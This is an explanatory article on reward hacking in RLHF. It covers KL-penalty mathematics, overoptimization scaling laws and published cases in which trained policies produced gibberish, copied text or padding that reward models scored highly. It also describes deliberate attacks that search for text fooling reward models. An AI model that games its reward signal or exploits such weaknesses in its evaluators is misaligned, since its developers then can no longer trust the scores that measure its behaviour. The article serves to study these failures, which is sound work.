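# Degenerate outputs in published cases of RLHF reward hacking

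## How training on a learned reward produces degenerate text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People compare outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the method widely known, and it remains one stage in the training of most conversational models.

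Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. In RLHF, it can produce degenerate outputs, which score high on the learned reward but which the designers consider failures when they read them. Since 2019, researchers have published examples that include gibberish, summaries made of copied sentences, stock reassurance, stray formatting, and padding.

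### Comparisons, reward model, policy

Two OpenAI papers set out the procedure for language models in roughly its current form. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to story continuations and summaries, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, using models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Both start from an existing language model ρ, which gives each output y a probability ρ(y|x) after a prompt x. The model being trained, called the policy π, begins as a copy of ρ.

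The first step is to collect comparisons. Raters read a prompt with two or more outputs and pick the best one. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four outputs at a time, while Stiennon and colleagues showed them two. An early version of Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project asked raters to score outputs from 1 to 10, but they found it hard to give consistent scores.

The second step is to train a reward model, a network r that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. With pairs of outputs, training minimises this loss:

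loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ) ]

E is the average over the comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability that the rater picks the first output. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The loss depends only on outputs that raters saw. The reward model still assigns a score to a string unlike any of them, but nothing in its training has moved that score towards a rater's judgment.

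In the third step, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization in both papers) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In Ziegler and colleagues' main runs, the reward model scored 2 million outputs after learning from at most 60,000 human labels.

The algorithm does not maximise r alone. It maximises a penalised reward:

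R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The log ratio, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL divergence between π and ρ, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. If an output has become a thousand times more probable than it was under ρ, the penalty subtracts 6.9β from its reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near the range where r is valid. In the story task, raters judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and relevant. A run without it produced gibberish with a near-perfect score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as still the most popular safeguard of its kind.

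### What the penalty lets through

The average of R has an exact maximum, and its form explains a good deal about degenerate text. Write Z(x) for the sum of ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs y, and define

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

For any policy π, the average of R then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt maximizes the average of R. Its probability for each output is the starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

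Suppose all ordinary text gets the same reward, but an error in the reward model gives one worthless string a reward 12 higher. Suppose also that the starting model produces this string once in a billion outputs. The string's share of the optimal policy's outputs depends on β as follows.

| β | Multiplier exp(12/β) | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^5 | 0.016% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 × 10^7 | 2.7% |
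| 0.6 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 99.99% |

Halving the coefficient β from 1 to 0.5 turns the string from a rare output into nearly everything the policy writes. A policy that always prints the string has raised its probability from 10^(−9) to 1, a log ratio of 20.7, so it incurs a penalty of 20.7β for a gain of 12. That is a net loss of 8.7 at β = 1 and a net gain of 1.6 at β = 0.5. The policy breaks even at about β = 0.58.

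The penalty depends on how improbable the text was under the starting model, which affects the kinds of degenerate output to expect. If a stock phrase that the starting model used once in a thousand outputs gets the same undeserved advantage of 12, its share at β = 1 is 99.4%, compared with 0.016% for the one-in-a-billion string. A penalty strong enough to suppress gibberish may therefore still do little to suppress fluent, familiar text that the reward model badly overrates.

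Values of β from different papers are hard to compare because reward models differ in scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1 over the starting model's outputs and used β = 0.1 for news summaries. On that scale, a one-in-a-billion string overtakes text of average score once it scores about two standard deviations higher. For the story tasks, they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target, which was 10 nats for positive sentiment (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). Since the divergence is an average, the model could produce the string in about half of all outputs and still meet the 10-nat target.

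This describes the optimum, and real training can stop well short of it. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward at each KL divergence and found their policies significantly below it after 2 million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap. A string that the starting model produces once in a billion samples would appear 0.002 times on average in two million. Reinforcement learning therefore has to reach such text in stages, through intermediate outputs that score slightly better than similar outputs, so an error in the reward model may go unexploited because no such path leads to it.

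### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where the reward model's score keeps rising but people judge the output to be getting worse. To measure it, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked human raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the raters' preference fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' choices.

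Human comparisons are too expensive for drawing such a curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies. They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted were:

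best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their curves declined later and more gently. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

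Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to optimization moving the outputs away from the text on which the proxy was trained, to where the proxy tracks the gold score less closely. Their reason is that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. Choosing outputs by proxy score would partly select for favorable noise, so the gold score would rise less than the proxy score, but it would still rise at every step.

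Gao and colleagues also found the KL penalty less useful than its popularity suggests. In their runs the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with it. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Lambert contradicts them, writing that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues' claim at least rests on a reported measurement, though from a single set-up. Both accounts agree that the penalty limits how far the policy moves, which is all the worked example above assumes.

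Later work has extended the curve in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy straight from the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted there as well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, although a quadratic in d did about equally well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. In their model, which treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

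σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the 300,000 comparisons in their largest dataset give a logarithm of only 13.3 nats. Movement beyond that cannot raise the ceiling, and collecting ten times as many comparisons would add just 2.3 nats. The predicted form fitted their experiments closely (R² between 97% and 99%), with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the judge. Those experiments used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so the 13.3 nats should not be read as a limit for an ordinary RLHF run.

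A gold reward model can fail to detect some degenerate text. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. When raters favour something the designers did not want, as they did with the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' work, the reward model can predict the raters' preferences correctly, and the measured quality need not fall.

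### What counts as a case

Attributing bad text to reward hacking requires evidence that someone optimized a learned reward and that the output scored high on it. It also requires the text itself, or a description detailed enough for a reader to judge it. Scaling curves alone are not enough, because they show how much quality fell but not whether the policy was writing nonsense, flattery or very long answers.

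Training collapse can also produce degenerate text, when a bad setting or a bug breaks the policy during reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that a very large KL divergence can be a sign of this. The text alone is often not enough to distinguish collapse from reward hacking, so the reward score has to be checked too. If the reward rose as the text degenerated, the reward model is at fault, but if the reward also fell, the cause is more likely the optimizer or the code.

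Ziegler and colleagues reported an accident that shows why the score has to be recorded. A bug in their code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy trained towards the lowest-rated text while staying close to natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The output was fluent, extreme and plainly a product of optimization, but it was the kind of text that raters scored very low. The incident does not count as reward hacking, because the cause was a sign error.

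Language models can also get stuck repeating text without any RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues mention that beam search, which generates text by tracking several of the most probable continuations at once, can lead to repetition. When a model trained with RLHF repeats itself, it is therefore useful to compare it with its starting model under the same sampling settings, because only a difference between the two can be evidence that the reward caused the repetition.

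### The misattribution of text-davinci-002

Even careful observers can be wrong about whether a model was optimized against a learned reward. In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published a forum post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" about text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered through its API. Mode collapse here means a drastic bias towards particular completions. The post is now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse* and begins with a correction, because multiple credible sources told janus that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF.

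The behaviour described in the post was real. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model nearly always answered that the question has no single answer, and it often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the original davinci model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue from there, the text often returned to the same closing sentence, in one instance word for word. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, hardly changed the answers at 1.4 and made them incoherent at 1.9.

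The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning on a learned reward. OpenAI trained it to imitate good examples selected by people, including outputs that raters had scored highly. Nearly everyone had assumed that reinforcement learning explained the model's oddities, which was plausible because training towards a reward tends to concentrate probability on a few outputs. The correction recounts months of conversations with dozens of people about oddities "due to RLHF", in which no one objected. Only afterwards did janus find a side note in an OpenAI blog post, quoted in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which said that the models on offer came from a "similar but slightly different" method using the same human feedback data.

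The correction does not retract the observations, and it maintains that RLHF seems to cause similar effects in other models. Sources disagree about whether text-davinci-002 collapses more than its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The follow-up post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports more collapse in text-davinci-002, the supervised model, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models. A commenter on that post instead ranked davinci as the most diverse and text-davinci-003 as the least, based on an impression from working with samples. The post describes its own experiments as early.

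## Adversarial inputs, exaggerated preferences and unwanted rater preferences

A reward model may score bad text highly because it made a mistake, because it learned a sensible preference but exaggerated it, or because it correctly predicted a rater preference that the designers don't want. Showing the text to the same raters and training on their choices should correct a mistake or an exaggeration, but it would only reinforce an unwanted preference that the raters actually hold.

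### Definitions and a toy case

Some features of an output, such as list items or repetitions of a phrase, can vary in amount. When only the amount k of one such feature changes, h(k) is the average score that raters would give the output, and r(k) is the reward model's score.

- In an adversarial input, r(k) is above r(0), but h(k) is no higher than h(0) at any k. The score comes from an error in the reward model, and raters would not favour the feature in any amount.
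- In an exaggerated preference, h(k) rises up to some amount and then falls, while r(k) keeps rising. The policy produces more of the feature than raters want.
- In an unwanted rater preference, h(k) and r(k) rise together across the amounts that the policy produces. The reward model is right about the raters, and the designers wanted something else.

Each verdict applies to one feature of an output, so a single output can receive more than one verdict. The verdicts also depend on who the raters are and what instructions they have. For example, hurried raters may like a confident falsehood that careful raters would mark down.

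Suppose that raters score an answer with k list items at h(k) = 2k − 0.25k². They like four items best, are indifferent between eight items and none, and dislike anything longer. Suppose also that the reward model is a straight line fitted only to answers with zero to three items. The raters score these answers 0, 1.75, 3 and 3.75, and the least-squares line is r(k) = 0.25 + 1.25k. This line is within 0.25 of each score and ranks every pair of these answers correctly, so testing it on more comparisons of the same kind would reveal no errors. But for an answer with twelve items, the model gives a reward of 15.25, while the raters' score is −12.

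In a hypothetical case of an adversarial input, a meaningless string replaces the list item. Raters deduct one point each time the string occurs, but an error in the reward model gives it the same rising line as the list item. In the remaining hypothetical case, an unwanted preference, raters add 1.25 points for each instance of something the designers never wanted, such as a sentence copied from the source.

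| k | Reward (all cases) | Raters: list items | Raters: meaningless string | Raters: copied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 3 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| 8 | 10.25 | 0 | −8 | 10 |
| 12 | 15.25 | −12 | −12 | 15 |

The reward is the same in every case, so reward alone cannot distinguish the cases. At k = 12, even the raters give the long list and the repeated string the same score. These two differ only in their ratings at small amounts, where adding two list items raises the rating by 3 points and adding two strings lowers it by 2.

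During training, raters would also see a policy that lengthens its lists improve before it gets worse, as policies did in the overoptimization experiments, whereas they would see a policy that adds the string get worse from the start. A rise followed by a fall is still weak evidence of exaggeration, because a policy can improve in ordinary ways for a while and then start producing an adversarial input.

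Researchers often call reward-hacked text "out of distribution", meaning unlike the outputs used to train the reward model. If the training data stopped at three of each, the label applies equally to twelve list items, twelve meaningless strings and twelve copied sentences. It also misses some errors. Had the data covered zero to six list items, the best straight-line fit for k items would have been 1.25 + 0.5k. That reward model would score six items above four (4.25 against 3.25), although raters give six items a 3 and four items a 4. The error falls inside the training range, because a straight line cannot fit scores that rise and then fall. Answers better than any in the comparisons are also out of distribution, although they are not errors.

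### What each test can show

The most basic test is to collect new human ratings of the text. If people like it as much as the reward model predicts, the case is an unwanted rater preference. If they dislike it, the reward model is wrong, but the ratings don't show whether it exaggerated a real preference or rewarded something worthless.

Language models are a risky substitute for people in judging adversarial text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to generate text that reward models overrate, then asked people and language models to judge it. For one reward model, human annotators confirmed 83% of the failures, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since a language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. But Bukharin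 and colleagues warn that adversarial text may also fool the language models judging it.

To tell an exaggerated preference from an adversarial input, researchers need ratings of outputs with different amounts of the feature, especially small amounts. For example, they could cut a twelve-item list to three items and ask raters whether they prefer it to no list. A plot of reward against the amount of the feature can only hint at the answer.

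These ratings are useful only if somebody has picked out the right feature. Removing that feature while leaving everything else unchanged tests whether it was responsible for the score. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test by asking raters to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model therefore overvalued length even in small edits to ordinary summaries. It could still detect a change of meaning, scoring the original summary above a version with the participants' roles swapped 97.2% of the time.

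Scoring the text with other reward models shows whether only one model makes the error or many do. A shared error suggests a common source, such as similar training data, but it does not show whether the text is an adversarial input, an exaggerated preference or an unwanted rater preference, because reward models can also agree when they correctly predict what raters like. Disagreement is informative mainly in extreme cases. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed and measured the correlation between the models' disagreement about a response and its quality, as scored by a gold reward model. The correlation was −0.05 across ordinary responses and −0.70 across responses from the researchers' attack.

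The likelihood of the text under the starting model indicates how far training had to move the policy to produce it. It therefore helps in judging whether ordinary RLHF would produce a given failure, but it is a weak guide to the verdict. A worthless stock phrase may be quite probable, and a list of twelve items may be rare even though raters like short lists.

### The argument that policies will find adversarial inputs

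*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that training against a learned overseer tends to exploit it. Applied to RLHF, the argument has these premises:

1. A reward model is a neural network that has learned from limited data.
2. Neural networks of this kind have adversarial inputs.
3. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly.

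If all of them hold, a policy that trains for long enough should find adversarial inputs, whether or not anyone intends an attack.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that neural networks, which include reward models, have adversarial inputs. It cites image classification, where tiny changes to a picture have fooled classifiers since 2013 despite intense work on defences. Its most relevant example is from the board game Go, where FAR AI's researchers trained an adversary that beat a superhuman version of the program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. They chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they are designed to withstand an opponent. The essay's "best guess" is that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every current system that does a non-trivial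 task.

The Go result is also relevant to the search premise, because the adversary was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It started from random behaviour and was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a hardened version. The essay concludes that even a fairly unsophisticated policy should easily be able to exploit its overseer. It rates the risk for RLHF as high in a table it describes as subjective.

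The premises establish that some bad text scores highly and that training pushes towards high scores, but this conclusion also requires that training gets from ordinary answers to that text. An adversary in Go doesn't have to stay close to normal play, whereas an RLHF policy starts with readable text, can learn only from outputs it happens to sample, and is usually penalised for drifting. With enough training and no penalty, the policy may still reach the bad text, but developers try to avoid that kind of run.

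As direct evidence about reward models, the essay says that they still give high scores to gibberish, and a footnote cites samples that Stiennon and colleagues published from a heavily over-optimized summarizer. "Gibberish" is an overstatement, because most of the samples still state the problem in the original post, though they are ungrammatical and full of the same misspelt complaints. They may also contain something that raters favour in moderation, such as packing many details into one sentence. Ruling this out would require ratings of summaries that contain only a little of it.

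The most developed objection comes from a commenter on the essay, who argued that RLHF only needs a reward model that is mostly right about the text the current policy writes, not one that withstands every input. The commenter reasoned that if people keep rating that text, each exploit shows up in the data and the next reward model corrects it. On this view, a vulnerable reward model only requires more human ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer. A respondent accepted much of this but objected that if each correction fixes only the exploit that raters saw, the number of ratings could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and train on human ratings directly. The respondent added that deliberate adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable, so RLHF, which does such training only by accident, is unlikely to do better. The commenter answered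 that frequent enough updates make a fully robust reward model unnecessary.

Both sides consider the KL penalty relevant and accept that a fixed reward model will fail if optimized hard enough. They disagree about how well each correction generalizes, which is an empirical question. The answer affects how to interpret the published cases, many of which come from experiments that optimized one fixed reward model without further human ratings.

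### Spurious correlation as a rival explanation

Reward hacking can occur even when a reward model has no blind spots. In any set of comparisons, some features are common in the outputs raters choose but aren't why they chose them, or are a reason only up to a point. A reward model that learns these correlations will score outputs too highly once a policy is trained to produce more of those features.

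*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* presents two prevailing explanations of overoptimization. The first, "OOD robustness", is close to Gao and colleagues' explanation that training moves outputs away from the text the reward model was trained on. The second, "reward mis-specification", is that learned rewards contain spurious correlations and so favour unintended behaviour. The paper does not call either explanation adversarial.

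The paper's measurements suggest that the two problems occur together. In the methods it studies, the log ratio between the trained policy and its starting model serves as an implicit reward. Output length explained more of this reward in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion, and more when the policy had a small KL budget. The paper hypothesizes that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features, which can cause errors out of distribution. The straight line in the toy case similarly extends a real correlation in the data to inputs outside them, where it produces errors.

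If the cause is a spurious correlation, the hacked text should have a feature that was more common among chosen outputs than among rejected ones, and other reward models trained on the same comparisons should also overrate the text. If the cause is a blind spot in one network, the text should have no such feature, and a network trained from a different random seed may well give it a low score.

The cause of an error does not determine its category. For example, most of the chosen answers in a dataset might come from a model that ended every answer with the same odd mark, which raters ignored. A reward model could learn to reward the mark, and a policy might then print it fifty times, annoying raters who had not liked even a single one. This output would still be an adversarial input, even though a spurious correlation caused the error.

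### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Research on image classifiers complicates the idea of an "error in the reward model". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial images work because the classifier has learned something true. They define a feature f as a function that assigns a number to an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if

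E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an adversary may make to the image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. It helps a classifier on normal images, but an adversary can reverse it with a change that people do not notice. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use such features whenever they help.

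Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. They trained new classifiers on it and tested them on normal, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 63.3% with randomly chosen wrong labels, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so the features a person could see would lead a classifier to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

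Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could not learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes the distinction between bugs and features less clear. It argues that some non-robust features respond to patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with meaningful ones, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset.

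Applied to RLHF, the result means that a worthless string could score well because similar patterns really did accompany the answers raters chose. The string is still an adversarial input if raters would not favour it in any amount, because the reward model is then wrong about that string, however well the underlying pattern predicts their choices elsewhere. Classification is harder when a garbled passage contains distorted pieces of something raters like, because the answer depends on how finely one divides the text into features. In such cases, it may be more accurate to describe the pieces separately than to give the whole passage one label.

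Testing hacked text on other reward models can help distinguish a predictive pattern from a bug, because a bug in one set of weights should transfer poorly. Ilyas and colleagues found that their adversarial images transferred more often to network designs that learned better from the seemingly mislabelled data, as one would expect if the networks relied on the same patterns. For reward models, a more direct experiment would label hacked text as the chosen output, train a new reward model on those comparisons alone, and check whether it predicts raters' choices between ordinary answers. Success would show that the hacked text carried information about real preferences.

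### Optimized gibberish

The clearest published example of an adversarial input to a reward model comes from a deliberate attack. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for non-linguistic text with high scores. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight outputs with an answer written by GPT-5.

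| Text | Average reward | Share scoring above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized gibberish | +43.78 | 100% |
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |

When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacking policy repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among punctuation and scraps of several languages. This output scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. The attack also worked on a reward model built on Qwen, a different family of language models. On that model, the gibberish averaged +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5's answers and −7.94 for random tokens. About 93% of the gibberish outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

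Both reward models gave very low scores to random tokens, which are a useful control because they are about as far out of distribution as text can be. Being out of distribution is therefore not enough to get a high reward, and the search had to find particular patterns.

Zhang and colleagues shortened the outputs from another version of the attack, which averaged +33.64 on the Skywork model, and scored them again. Every shortened version up to 1,792 tokens averaged less than GPT-5's answers, but extending the text from 1,792 to 2,048 tokens raised the average from about +7 to more than +30. This sudden jump looks more like a blind spot than an exaggerated preference, which would more naturally produce a reward that climbs steadily with the amount of the preferred feature, as the line does in the toy case.

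The obvious classification is adversarial input, but the evidence for it is weaker than the scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings of the full outputs or of smaller amounts, though few readers would need ratings to see that the story about the dog failed. They also report no scores from other reward models, which is a more serious omission because those scores would help show whether the gibberish exploits a quirk of one network or a pattern that many have learned. The attack succeeded on two reward models, but it used a separate search for each, so it does not show that the same string would score highly on both.

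### Readable failures

Bukharin and colleagues looked for adversarial responses closer to ordinary language. They trained a policy to raise its score on a target reward model while lowering its score on another, on the theory that text the two models score very differently is likely to be bad. Each of the three leading reward models they attacked had a different weakness. One based on Gemma gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Of two models from Nvidia's Nemotron series, the 70-billion-parameter one gave high scores to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to text without punctuation.

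Four annotators judged 50 pairs of responses for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as a success if the annotators preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies on the reward alone, for three times the training length that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Deliberate attack | Training on the reward alone |
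|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

These ratings rule out an unwanted rater preference as the explanation for most of the attack's outputs, but they do not show how raters would respond to smaller amounts of the same features. Raters might welcome a single restatement of the question at the start of a long answer, so repeating the prompt could be an exaggerated preference. They are unlikely to want any amount of gibberish in the middle of a text, or missing punctuation in a formal answer, so both are more likely to be adversarial inputs. Restoring the punctuation and scoring the text again would show whether its absence caused the high score.

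The attacks transferred weakly between reward models in the Skywork case and not at all between the Nemotron models. That fits bugs specific to each model better than shared predictive patterns, but the method itself causes some of the failure to transfer. When the target was the Gemma-based model or the 340B model, the policy lost reward for any text that the 70B model scored highly, so the search discarded errors the two models shared. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss text that all the reward models overrate.

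### What ordinary training would reach

Neither attack reproduces ordinary RLHF. Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty, and their search started from scrambled text whose score averaged −18.15 before optimization. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers that already score reasonably well. It would have to move gradually from those to the gibberish, perhaps through partly readable text, and their experiment did not test whether it could.

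A rough calculation indicates how strong the usual KL penalty must be to outweigh the gibberish's extra reward. Suppose that ordinary answers score as well as GPT-5's, so that the gibberish gains 26.3 points. If the starting model gives each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always prints the string incurs a penalty of about 14,100β, and the gain exceeds the penalty only if β is below 0.0019. Repetitive text is easier to predict, however, and at an average of one nat per token the threshold rises to about 0.013. Both probabilities are guesses, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how likely the text is under any starting model.

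Bukharin and colleagues' experiments are closer to ordinary training because they include policies that optimized the reward alone. The results are evidence against the prediction that such policies will soon find adversarial inputs. In a simulated setting with a gold reward model, an output counted as a success if it scored above average on the trained reward model but more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. The deliberate attack succeeded on every test prompt, while training on the reward alone succeeded on 1.34% of them. The over-optimized policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, which looks more like a mildly exaggerated preference. Even the deliberate attack relied on the second reward model. Its success rate on the training prompts fell from 93% to 16% when it weighted the two models equally instead of heavily penalizing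 agreement between them.

Those policies trained for only 150 steps in the simulated setting and 240 in the realistic one, so they provide little evidence about much longer runs. Another result from the same experiments also favours the adversarial account. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attack outputs to the comparison data as rejected responses and trained new reward models. Policies trained against these models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. If correcting the weaknesses found by an attack delays ordinary reward hacking, the attack's success and reward hacking probably share some causes. The extra data may also have taught the reward models something more general, since a method that simply paired good responses with responses to other prompts was a strong competitor.

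The attack stopped working after two rounds of this retraining. This supports the commenter who expected corrections to generalize, but only to a limited extent, because the retrained models faced the same kind of attack that had produced their new training data.

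## Gibberish and broken grammar

Zhang and colleagues found high-scoring gibberish by deliberately searching for it, but ordinary training runs have also produced broken text. A policy trained for positive sentiment gave every printed passage the same meaningless ending, and a translation model turned hundreds of unrelated sentences into the same garbled hotel review. A summarization policy wrote ungrammatical summaries that are harder to classify because they mostly kept to the subject of the post.

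### Positive sentiment without a KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, and in one run they left out the KL penalty. They print two continuations for each of three passages, and all six read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Before this training, the model had continued one of the passages with "had no idea how to release that gift". The trained model's average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment.

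Ziegler and colleagues wanted to test their method on a known reward function, so they trained a small classifier to separate positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log odds of "positive" as the reward, with no human comparisons of continuations. The classifier scored each passage together with the 24 tokens that the policy added. Its training would not have led it to penalize broken sentences, since positive and negative reviews were presumably both readable.

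Some of the gibberish looks like scraps of product reviews. "Easily" and "instantly" are plausible words of praise, and "These" and "sound" might come from headphone reviews, though that is a guess. A score of +8 doesn't require any single word to have a large effect. If the string's eleven words and punctuation marks contributed equally, each would add 0.73 to the log odds, roughly doubling the odds of a positive review. A neural classifier doesn't simply add up words, but the arithmetic shows how modest but real correlations could produce near certainty about text that nobody would write.

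If that is how the string got its score, its cheerful words could be an exaggerated preference. In a related experiment, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to reward "positive and happy" continuations, and those raters might well have liked one such word in a normal sentence. They probably wouldn't have liked any amount of "These These These", so that part looks adversarial. Settling the question would require removing the words one at a time and rescoring the string, then asking raters about ordinary continuations with a single word added. The paper reports neither test.

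With a KL penalty, a policy trained on the same classifier wrote fluent text instead of gibberish, although the influence of the reviews was still visible. One character exclaims, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." Another continuation praises a story and recommends reading it again. The classifier was still a poor substitute for the raters, who for 77% of the passages preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons.

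### What keeps the text fluent

The log ratio in the KL penalty splits into two terms:

β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) = β log π(y|x) − β log ρ(y|x)

Subtracting the first term from the reward gives the policy an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading its probability over many outputs. Subtracting the second term rewards text that was already probable under the starting model.

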